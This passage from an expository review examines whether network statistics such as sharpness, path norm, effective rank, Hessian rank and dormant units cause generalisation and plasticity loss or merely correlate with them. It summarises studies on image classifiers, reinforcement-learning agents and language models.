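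Real networks behave similarly. *Path-SGD* (2015) reports a very large gap on handwritten digits between training from balanced weights and training from an unbalanced rewrite of the same network. A well-chosen rewrite can improve training. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescaled ReLU networks before training without changing their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the rescaled networks matched the accuracy reached from the usual starting weights in two-thirds as many passes through the data. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports that switching to an equivalent set of weights with a chosen sharpness or curvature improves generalisation.

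These results don't establish that the statistic itself made the difference, because rescaling also changes the size of every gradient. In five pairs of matched runs, Opazo kept the flatness bound in one run at about 100 times its value in the other by altering only a component of the weights that cancels out of the predictions. Grokking, the late jump in accuracy on new data, still began at the same step in both runs of every pair. A rewrite is most informative when researchers keep training both versions and compare them.

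### Statistics that ignore rewrites

One response is to design a statistic that stays the same when the network is rewritten without changing its outputs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* describes a way to assess flatness that measures the size of a change to the weights by its effect on the predictions, so rescaling the weights makes no difference. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a statistic meant to predict how well a representation will serve a new task should stay the same when the representation is multiplied by any invertible matrix, because the best linear classifier on top of it still achieves the same loss.

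This fix doesn't work for counts of directions, because an invertible matrix can turn any set of r non-zero variances into any other. A count based on the variances that is invariant to all such matrices can therefore depend only on r, which is the ordinary rank. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related result for scores that compare two representations. If such a score is invariant to all invertible matrices, it can't distinguish between full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of examples. They also point out that gradient descent learns faster along strong directions, so the scale that such a score discards affects training. They prefer invariance only to rotations and uniform changes of scale, which effective rank and the participation ratio already have.

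A statistic that stays the same under one kind of rewrite can still change under another. Multiplying a network's features by any invertible matrix doesn't change the lowest loss a linear classifier can achieve on them, but appending a domain label can lower it, even if the original head ignores that label. Opazo's corrected bound is unaffected by the rewrite that inflated the original bound, but it was still over 100 times the exact relative flatness in the networks he trained on modular addition.

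A statistic that stayed the same under every rewrite might still predict accuracy without affecting it. It would be a property of the function the network computes, but functions differ in many ways at once, and accuracy might depend on one of the other differences. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that the meaning of sharpness depends on the function being learned, since some problems have flat best solutions and others have sharp ones. In the invented example with the shared cause H, S could stay the same under every rewrite, and raising it would still not change accuracy.

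## Checking a correlation across many training conditions

Researchers test whether a statistic predicts performance by training many networks under different settings and checking whether the statistic ranks them in the right order of performance. Most of this work concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Learning theory offers many measures that should be larger when the gap is larger, such as the size of the weights or the sharpness of the minimum.

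### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on image classifiers. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and dropout (the share of units randomly switched off during training). Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They ran the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, training more than 10,000 networks in total. They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01. If they had instead stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

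To score a measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares networks two at a time. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, so it runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Batch size | Measure | Gap |
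|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 6% |
| B | 32 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 512 | 3 | 9% |
| D | 512 | 4 | 8% |

Pairs A–B and C–D disagree and the other four agree, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Yet when two networks have the same batch size, the measure always ranks them in the wrong order. The positive correlation comes entirely from batch size, which raises both the measure and the gap.

The same thing can happen in the real data. With three equally common depths, two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that recorded only a network's depth, with ties broken at random, would reach a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, repeated this for each of the seven hyperparameters, and averaged the results. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this controlled score.

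| Measure | Overall τ | Only depth varies | Only learning rate varies | Only dropout varies | Average over all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.43 |

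The sharpness measure did best. It depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%. The spectral bound uses each layer's spectral norm, which is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In theory a larger bound goes with a larger gap, but in these networks it went with a smaller one.

The sign of a correlation can even depend on network depth. One measure in the study multiplies the sizes of all the layers' weights, and its overall τ was −0.30. Another takes the d-th root of that product, where d is the number of layers, and multiplies it by d. Its τ was +0.42. The two formulas rank networks of equal depth identically, so the reversal comes entirely from comparisons between networks of different depths. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*,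 found a similar effect with width. They deleted a network's smallest weights until the training loss began to rise. Wider networks, which had lower test error, kept more weights but a smaller fraction of their original total.

### Whether the measure adds to the hyperparameters

The controlled score still can't tell whether a hyperparameter changes the gap through the measure or by a separate route. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which asks whether the measure helps to predict which of two networks has the larger gap when some of their hyperparameters are already known. It has five steps:

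1. For each pair of networks, record whether the first has the higher measure and whether it has the larger gap.
2. Choose up to two hyperparameters and sort the pairs into groups by the values of those hyperparameters.
3. In each group, calculate the mutual information between the two answers, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
4. Average over the groups and divide by the uncertainty about the gap that remains when only the hyperparameters are known. A score of 0 means that the measure adds nothing, and 1 means that it settles the question.
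5. Repeat for other choices of hyperparameters and keep the lowest score.

Suppose the two answers match in 80% of pairs in one group, and each answer is "yes" half the time. Knowing the measure then reduces the uncertainty about the gap from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, or by 28%. If the answers match in half the pairs, the uncertainty doesn't change. If they match in 20%, it again falls by 28%, because a measure that is reliably backwards is just as informative.

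The number of weights scored 0.02 with no hyperparameters known and zero in the final result. The sharpness measure fell from 0.174 to 0.054. A score of 0.054 is high on this test, where random guesses scored about 0.0001 and the true gap with random noise added (a standard deviation of five percentage points) scored 0.050. Another version of the spectral bound had the highest final score, 0.056, but its overall τ was −0.58. A good score on this test therefore doesn't support the theory behind a measure, since the correlation can run in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

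The test can also be confounded. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that holding two hyperparameters fixed leaves the others free to act as common causes. Fixing all seven does not help, because every measure then scores zero. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that hyperparameters affect the generalization gap only by changing some measure, and they describe their method as a small step towards finding causes.

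### Scoring a measure by its worst condition

Dziugaite and colleagues raised the more basic objection that averaging across conditions can hide a failure in one of them. A measure that is right in nine conditions and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 10%, but a theory that explains generalisation should not fail completely anywhere in the range it is meant to cover. They proposed judging each measure by its worst condition instead.

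They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten random seeds for each. They define an environment as a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. Each combination has ten networks, so an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. The measure's error in an environment is the weighted share of these pairs for which it predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap. Pairs whose gaps clearly differ get more weight, and the team discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise in the test set. The final score is the highest error in any environment, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

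All 24 measures scored 1. For each of them, there was at least one environment in which it got the direction wrong every time.

Most measures predicted the gap well when training-set size changed. This is partly because the team divided every measure by the square root of the number of examples, which lowers it as the training set grows. Even so, some products of weight norms grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks, while the gap shrank. When the learning rate changed, measures based on norms did better than the rest. No measure predicted the gap well when width changed, but only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons had a large enough difference in the gap to use.

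Depth produced the most failures, and many measures were wrong in most of the depth environments. A flatness measure that takes the size of the weights into account worked well when depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted the effect of depth perfectly. Another measure's depth failures on SVHN all occurred in ten environments with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training examples. An average would not have shown this pattern, but a user who knows about it can still rely on the measure elsewhere.

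The result is less damning than it sounds, because one bad environment out of many is enough to give a measure the worst score, and each environment contains only 20 networks. When the team pooled environments that changed the same setting in the same way, some measures had a worst error well below 1. In a separate test of predicting the size of the gap, many measures beat a baseline that ignored them. The 24 measures also did not include the worst-case sharpness measure that ranked first in Jiang and colleagues' study, so this experiment does not show how that measure would have performed.

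### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Both studies test whether a measure moves in the right direction when the gap changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, test the converse, whether the measure stays stable when performance does. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training barely affects the network's test error but greatly changes the measure's value or trend. They change one training setting at a time and track the measure as the training set grows, as training continues past 100% training accuracy, and as the data become harder.

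Much of Zhang and Louis's evidence concerns the path norm, a strong candidate because, unlike sharpness, it doesn't change when ReLU units are rescaled. The path norm is the square root of the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. They also divide the sum by the number of training examples before taking the root. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000 for small training sets, but test error changed little throughout.

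The trend during training depended on the optimiser too. After the network had fitted all its training examples, the path norm slowly declined under SGD and rose under Adam. As the researchers replaced more labels with wrong ones, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten. An engineer using the path norm to detect bad data would therefore need to know which direction to expect for that exact training setup.

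A different measure, based on the size of the weights and how much random noise they can tolerate, varied less when the optimiser changed. But it gave nearly the same values for MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on the harder datasets.

Zhang and Louis also quantified fragility. They took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point and calculated the typical ratio between the two runs' values of each measure. The ratio was about 2.9 for the path norm and 1.1 for the steadiest of the noise-based measures. For the product of the layers' spectral norms it was above 10²⁸, partly because modest differences in each layer multiply across dozens of layers. The number of weights had a ratio of 1, the best possible, but it predicts generalisation badly, so a low ratio does not show that a measure is useful.

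One objection is that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because the optimiser affects what a network learns. Zhang and Louis reply that a measure should respond only when the predictions change. But their ratio compares runs matched by test error, and two networks with the same error can make different mistakes. A true cause can also change while the error stays the same, if another cause offsets the change.

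They recommend measuring the function a network computes rather than its weights. Their example is an upper limit on the error, calculated from the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. A lower probability gives a higher limit. The limit rose as labels became noisier, and it ranked the three datasets correctly. However, it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it gives the same value for a good run and a bad run of the same model.

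### Two training schedules that produce the same predictions

A theorem about scale-invariant networks gives a clear example of fragility. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged. Many modern networks are approximately scale-invariant because they have layers that normalise their inputs. Making the weights of a scale-invariant network ten times larger makes its gradients ten times smaller. A training step must also be ten times longer to change the larger weights by the same proportion, so the learning rate has to be 100 times higher.

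Zhang and Louis turn this into a recipe. Take an ordinary run with a fixed learning rate η and fixed weight decay, and let θₜ be its weights after t steps. Choose a number α slightly below 1, within a range that the theorem specifies. Then train a second network with the learning rate η × α^(−2t−1) at step t, and adjust the weight decay at each step by a matching formula. The second network's weights are

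α^(−t) × θₜ

at every step, so the two networks make identical predictions throughout training. With α = 0.9995, for instance, the second network's weights are about 150 times larger after 10,000 steps.

Rewriting a finished network usually changes how it learns at the next step, but here the schedule compensates, so the two runs never diverge. When Zhang and Louis tried such schedules on a small digit classifier, test error stayed almost flat while the path norm and the noise-based measures rose by many orders of magnitude. This particular change does not affect effective rank or the participation ratio, because neither depends on overall scale.

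### What a reversal rules out

Tests across conditions rely on invariance, the idea that a cause should keep its relation to its effect when conditions change. If the gap depends on its direct causes through a fixed rule, then someone who knows all of those causes can predict it in any condition that doesn't change the rule. Dziugaite and colleagues note that if the conditions include every possible intervention on the candidate causes, the causal predictor also has the lowest worst-case error. They do not claim that their own experiment identifies causes.

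The argument is about the full set of causes, whereas these tests examine one statistic at a time. A measure may rise with the gap in some conditions and fall with it in others. That reversal would rule out the measure as a cause that always pushes the gap in one direction if nothing else that affects the gap had changed, but changing depth or learning rate alters many things at once.

This can hide a real cause, as a change to the invented model from the first section shows. If S is still H + e but A is now S − 2H + u, raising S by one unit always raises A by one unit. But when H varies between runs, a run whose S is one unit higher has an A that is 0.6 lower on average, because H raises S and directly lowers A. Among runs with the same H, the correlation is positive, so its sign differs between the two sets of runs even though the effect of S is the same in both.

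*Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) describes another correlation that a training setting hid. Its measure combines how much predictions vary between networks trained on the same data with how much the average prediction changes when the training data change. With a constant learning rate, the measure predicted the generalization gap only among runs with the same rate. Higher rates left more random noise in the final weights, which raised the measure without a matching rise in the gap. When the researchers averaged the weights over recent steps, or lowered the learning rate towards zero by the end of training, the measure correlated with the gap across learning rates. On CIFAR-10, the correlation also held across architectures and batch sizes.

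A cause can also have effects that depend on context. In Kulkarni and colleagues' language models, increasing the batch size first lowered the loss and then raised it. The researchers set the batch size themselves, so it was a cause, but it would fail any test that required the correlation to keep the same sign. Lyle and colleagues used sign reversals to test proposed causes of lost plasticity, but a reversal alone doesn't rule out a cause.

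Passing the test doesn't establish causation either. In the original version of the invented model, where A = 2H + u, S has no effect on A. But any experiment that changes H moves S and A in the same direction, so S passes however many values of H the experiment covers. Similarly, a network's error on a sample of test images predicts its error on other new images under almost any training recipe, but doesn't cause it.

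Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training picks the smallest weights that keep every training example's score at least a set distance from zero. Under this rule, small weights mean a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest example, which guarantees a low error, so the size of the weights is informative on any dataset. But doubling the weights after training does not move the boundary, so their size has no effect on the error, and an experiment that varied only the dataset would not reveal this.

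## Loss of plasticity: testing the proposed causes

After long training on one task, a network may learn the next task more slowly than a freshly initialised network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks and still struggle to learn a new one. The problem is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and its training targets keep changing. Many agents estimate the total future reward of each action and compute the target for each estimate partly from their own estimate for the next time step. The targets therefore change as the estimates improve, even if the task stays the same.

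Explanations of plasticity loss have centred on four internal statistics:

| Statistic | Definition | Why it might limit learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of the squared weights | An update of a given size changes large weights proportionally less |
| Feature rank | Number of directions that a layer's representations use | Later layers have fewer distinct features to combine |
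| Weight rank | The same count for a weight matrix | The layer passes on fewer directions |
| Inactive units | Share of units with little or no output | A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient |

Inactive units include dead units and dormant ones, which only have to be much less active than their neighbours. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) uses a common definition, which counts a unit as dormant if the average size of its output is less than 1% of the average for its layer. Halving every output in the layer therefore doesn't change which units are dormant.

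### A test on 128 agents

By 2023 researchers had proposed all four statistics as causes, but Lyle and colleagues found that nobody had tested them rigorously. They built small decision problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which an agent sees a picture from one of ten classes and chooses one of ten actions. In one version, the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the class. In another, they assigned the pictures to classes at random. In a third, only the correct action in the last class earns a reward, and a mistake in any class sends the agent to a random class. They trained 128 agents, varying the task, pictures, optimiser and random seed.

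The researchers measured plasticity by pausing training every 5,000 steps, copying the network and training the copy for 2,000 steps on random targets. They made these targets by passing the pictures through a random network, multiplying its output by 100,000 and taking the sine. Even slightly different pictures therefore get practically unrelated targets, so earlier learning should not help. They repeated the test with ten sets of targets and averaged the final losses. A rise in this average during an agent's training means the network has lost plasticity. They also centred the targets on the network's current average prediction. Predictions drift away from zero as the agent learns to earn rewards, so trained networks would otherwise have started at a disadvantage.

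Each of the four statistics correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. The sign depended on the image dataset for weight norm and weight rank, and on the reward function for feature rank and inactive units. For example, larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. All the correlations were weak, and many settings showed none.

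Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of the four causes loss of plasticity. A reversal makes a statistic unreliable as a diagnostic, but can't by itself rule it out as a cause.

Their case study suggests why the correlations were mixed. They trained a network to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then repeatedly reshuffled the labels, which made the gradients jump each time. The Adam optimiser divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With default settings, each step replaces 10% of the first average but only 0.1% of the second, so the numerator grows much faster than the denominator. If the gradient was negligible before the reshuffle and constant afterwards, the updates reach about 6.6 times their normal size within a dozen steps. In the experiment, Adam became unstable and most of the ReLU units died. Making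 the second average respond faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the failure.

In this example, dead units probably block learning, although the optimiser caused them to die. In other runs, networks lost plasticity without a similar loss of active units. If inactive units contribute to plasticity loss in some tasks but not others, pooling the tasks will produce weak and inconsistent correlations.

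### Curvature as an alternative

Lyle and colleagues proposed the curvature of the loss as a better explanation. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives this curvature along one direction in weight space. The team compared a network trained by gradient descent with a copy whose weights moved in random directions by steps of the same length. The largest eigenvalues grew in both, but faster in the trained network. Its gradients also began to conflict, so an update that helped with one input hurt another.

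The learning curves fitted this account. In copies taken late in training, the loss fell more slowly and more erratically. It did not level off early at a high value, as it would if the copies were trapped in a poor minimum. But the researchers did not put curvature through the sign test that the other four statistics had failed.

They then added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, to a standard Atari agent. Scores improved across a benchmark of 57 games, with three runs per game. They acknowledge that their evidence does not firmly establish that reduced plasticity loss caused the improvement. They found no obvious relation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and the agents' scores, although they computed the eigenvalues for only one run per game. In Freeway, the gradients for different inputs kept pointing in nearly the same direction in every run that failed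 to learn, while every successful run moved away from this pattern. They could not tell whether the pattern was a symptom or a cause of the failure to learn.

### Changing only the activation function

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, looked for counterexamples in a simpler problem. They trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images and periodically shuffled the labels. The networks differed only in their activation function: ReLU, leaky ReLU (which lets a small negative signal through), the smooth tanh function, or no non-linearity. They ran each condition 30 times.

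The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity, and the other two kinds did not. Feature rank fell in the tanh networks even though they kept their plasticity. In the leaky ReLU networks, the weight updates grew larger as learning got worse, which contradicts another popular explanation, that networks lose plasticity because their weights stop moving.

The researchers also trained leaky ReLU networks with a regulariser that encourages a high feature rank. The regulariser increased the rank, but the networks still lost plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both the rank and the error rose. The researchers concluded that low feature rank is a symptom of a deeper problem.

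Their own candidate is the rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, which counts the directions in which the loss curves. This differs from the sharpness that Lyle and colleagues emphasised, because a loss can become very steep in one direction while becoming flat in most others, and the rank captures only the flattening. The rank fell when plasticity fell in all four of their benchmarks. This evidence is still a correlation, and they measured an approximation to the Hessian built from the gradients of individual examples. They also say they do not know why networks lose these directions.

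### A high-rank network that cannot learn

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have nearly the highest possible effective rank and still be unable to learn a task. Their construction works for four or more inputs.

Input i is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of at least 100 ReLU units, and its output weights are all zero. For i from 1 to 98, hidden unit i has a weight of 0.5 on position i and −1 on every other position. Any other hidden units have a weight of −1 on every position. Each of the first 98 inputs therefore activates exactly one unit, which outputs 0.5. Inputs 99 and 100 activate no units, so their representations are all zeros.

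The matrix of representations has 98 equal singular values and the rest are zero, so its effective rank is 98.

Suppose the target is 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for all the others. The network outputs 0 for everything, so it is wrong only on the last two inputs. The gradient for an output weight is the error multiplied by the hidden unit's output, averaged over the inputs. The error is zero for the first 98 inputs, and the unit's output is zero for the last two, so the gradient is zero. The hidden weights receive no gradient either, because the error signal passes back through output weights that are zero. The network therefore stays at a loss of 0.01 (half the mean squared error) forever, whatever the learning rate or batch size.

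The same network can learn other tasks. If the targets 1 and −1 belong to inputs 1 and 2 instead, each of those inputs activates a unit, so the output weights receive a gradient and the loss can fall to zero. The effective rank is 98 in both cases because it depends on the inputs and weights but not on the labels.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random hidden weights can, with high probability, remove almost all of the loss on the original task in a single step. Their formula for the average behaviour of such a network implies that a very wide network of this kind has an effective rank of about 88. Selecting the network with the higher effective rank would therefore select the one that can't learn.

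Their version for classification is a little weaker. The proof covers only training on all the examples at once, because the gradients of individual examples are nonzero and cancel only when added together. The researchers describe both constructions as stylised. The constructions show that a high rank is not sufficient for plasticity, but not how often ordinary training produces such networks.

### Predicting progress from the new task's gradient

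To replace rank, Wang and colleagues propose a statistic called optimization readiness, which does use the new task's labels. It is the product of two quantities:

strength = |g|² / L

reliability = |g|² / average of |g_batch|²

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is the gradient over all its data, and g_batch is the gradient from one small batch. Strength is high when the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. Reliability is 1 when every batch gives the same gradient and close to 0 when the batch gradients mostly cancel out. If the loss is 0.5, |g|² is 0.1 and the average of |g_batch|² is 0.4, then strength is 0.2, reliability is 0.25 and readiness is 0.05. In the 100-input example, the gradient and the readiness are both zero.

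The researchers proved that if the loss is smooth enough and the learning rate is low enough, the expected fractional decrease in loss after one step is at least a constant times the readiness. The constant depends on the learning rate, the reliability and how quickly the gradient can change.

They then compared readiness with older statistics on two standard problems. One is a regression task whose inputs change slowly, and the other is Permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels differently for each task. They saved checkpoints throughout training, trained each one on new tasks for 1, 10 or 100 steps, and recorded the fractional fall in loss. The table gives the share of checkpoint pairs that each statistic ranked correctly, where chance is 50%.

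| Statistic | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of the representation | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Effective rank predicted learning well on Permuted MNIST, despite the theorem. The share of active units was misleading there, since checkpoints with more active units usually learned less. Lewandowski and colleagues had proposed the Hessian's rank as a more consistent explanation. It predicted learning less well than effective rank on Permuted MNIST, although Wang and colleagues had to approximate it for those networks.

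Readiness has an advantage mostly because it uses the gradient on the new task. In a further test, the researchers took the networks trained on Permuted MNIST and measured how much one training step improved them on scrambled pictures of clothing. Readiness ordered 97.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the squared size of the gradient alone and 88.9% for effective rank.

We would expect the gradient to predict the result of one gradient step. Predicting the improvement after 100 steps is more impressive, but anyone with labelled data from the new task could also train a copy of the network for 100 steps and measure the improvement directly. Readiness can take less work to measure. In the regression problem, it remained the most accurate statistic even when estimated from only ten examples. But it doesn't explain why a network's gradient has become weak or unreliable, which is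 what someone trying to prevent plasticity loss needs to know.

### The case for spectral collapse

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a single cause in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Spectral collapse means that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues have shrunk to nearly zero by the time a new task begins. They argue that dead units, low feature rank and large weights are all aspects of this collapse.

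Their theory uses a simplified network in which the set of active ReLU units never changes. The error on a new task then splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of a matrix that compares the gradients of the network's outputs. After K steps with learning rate η, the component for an eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by

(1 − ηλ)^K.

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and K = 1,000 steps, about 0.004% of the initial error remains along a direction with eigenvalue 1, while about 90% remains along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. A network with a limited number of steps can therefore learn a task only if its initial error is small or lies almost entirely along directions with large eigenvalues. For classification, a loss-weighted version of the same matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian.

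This theory correctly predicts that the 100-input network will fail, because the error lies entirely along the two directions whose eigenvalues are zero. The matrix's other 98 eigenvalues are all 0.25, so the network would look healthy if judged by the number of large eigenvalues. In the theory, whether the network fails depends on where the error lies. The number of large eigenvalues is only a rough substitute for this, and it gets better as the error spreads more evenly over the directions.

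In experiments on Continual ImageNet, where each task is to distinguish two new image classes, networks whose loss curved in more directions at the start of a task reached higher final accuracy. The number of curved directions collapsed before the networks began failing to learn. This order is evidence against the failure causing the collapse, but some earlier change in the network could still cause both.

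The interventions are the more important evidence. Prakash and colleagues added two terms to the training loss, one that penalises large weights and one that rewards a high effective rank in the layers' activations. They tested the terms separately and together on Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, a version of CIFAR-100 that adds classes over time, and a simulated walking robot on ground with changing friction. With both terms, the networks stayed plastic in all four settings. The weight penalty alone was enough in all but Continual ImageNet, while networks trained with only the rank term lost plasticity in all four.

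On Continual ImageNet, adding the rank term to the weight penalty turned a failure into a success, which is good evidence that the term can help. It evidently does not help by itself. One possible reason comes from the researchers' approximation, which treats the Hessian's rank in each layer as the rank of the incoming activations multiplied by the rank of the backpropagated error signals. If those ranks are 50 and 10, their product is 500. Doubling the first to 100 leaves the product at 500 if the second falls to 5.

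None of these interventions changes only the Hessian's eigenvalues. The combined regulariser also changes the weights and activations, so it could preserve plasticity and curvature through separate effects. Prakash and colleagues also found that other methods that preserve plasticity prevent spectral collapse. This would be expected if spectral collapse caused the loss of plasticity, but also if curvature were only a good indicator of whether a network can still learn. The paper's title says that collapse "drives" the loss of plasticity, while the discussion describes the causal claim as "empirical" and leaves how the eigenvalues evolve to future work.

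### Different results on different benchmarks

Robine and colleagues compared several training methods on two of the same kinds of problem. On Continual ImageNet, effective rank separated the methods well. Ordinary training ended with a rank of 92, and the methods that combined batch normalisation with a weight penalty ended between 257 and 333. On CIFAR-100 with classes added over time, effective rank did not order the methods, because the curves crossed repeatedly and six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than the uncertainty.

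On that benchmark, the relationship between weight size and dormant units was the opposite of what the usual account predicts. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the share of dormant units and the average size of the weights was −0.95, so networks with more dormant units tended to have smaller weights. Robine and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights of units that receive no gradient because nothing counteracts it. If they are right, inactivity changes the weight norm, rather than the other way round, and an alarm for growing weights would miss the problem.

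Dormancy was more informative on CIFAR-100, where half the units were dormant at the end of ordinary training, compared with under 5% for most of the other methods. But counting dormant units misses the opposite failure, in which a ReLU unit is active for almost every input and so behaves like a linear function. On Continual ImageNet, one method that resets dormant units nearly eliminated inactive units but left many units active for 75–95% of inputs, and it was less accurate than the other remedies.

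Robine and colleagues track each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is active, and control it by adjusting the unit's threshold. Holding the rate near 50% improved accuracy on both benchmarks, but the effect depended on the rest of the network. In Continual ImageNet networks with simplified normalisation layers, the same target raised accuracy by 0.19 percentage points with batch normalisation and lowered it by 0.53 points with layer normalisation. The layer-normalised networks had done best with firing rates spread across the whole range.

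### Language models of different sizes

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and image tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models learned eight languages in turn, on 5 billion tokens each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. They reset the optimiser before every task, so the outdated averages that destabilised Adam in the MNIST example could not explain any loss of plasticity.

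Many of the models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, because training on the other languages helped, but all of them eventually got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a curve in which the number of tasks before the decline grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so a model twice the size is trained on about 1.8 times as many tasks before it declines. Three of the smaller models also declined when the researchers mixed the eight languages throughout training, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

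Neither weight size nor dormancy followed the decline consistently:

| Parameters | Ability to learn Vietnamese | Average weight size | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Worsens from the first cycle | Tends to rise | No upward trend after cycle 5 |
| 53 million | Improves until cycle 7 | Rises steadily while learning improves | Tend to rise |
| 106 million | Worsens from cycle 8 | Falls from cycle 8 to cycle 20 | Tend to rise |

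The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three but showed no continuing rise in dormant units. In the larger two, the dormant units were concentrated in particular layers. More than 95% of units were dormant in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. An average over the whole network would greatly understate the share of dormant units in such a layer.

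The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They counted the heads that focused on very few positions and those that spread their attention almost evenly. The share of narrowly focused heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million-parameter one. The share with evenly spread attention rose before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model. In the 12-million-parameter model it rose only after the decline had begun, so it could not have started the decline there.

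## Training with the statistic pushed up or down

The language-model study of plasticity recorded weight size and dormancy without controlling either. A more direct test builds the statistic into the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss − α × statistic.

Training lowers the loss, so a positive α rewards high values of the statistic and a negative α penalises them. Researchers train networks from scratch with α above and below zero, check that the statistic moved as intended, and compare accuracy on new data with networks trained at α = 0. If the statistic changes a lot and accuracy does not, the statistic's usual value was not necessary for that accuracy. Lewandowski and colleagues ran half of such a test by raising feature rank, and their networks still lost plasticity.

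### Class selectivity

A unit in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. Such units are easy to interpret, so researchers often use them to explain how a network works. Before 2020, most evidence about their importance came from ablation, in which researchers set a unit's output to zero in a trained network.

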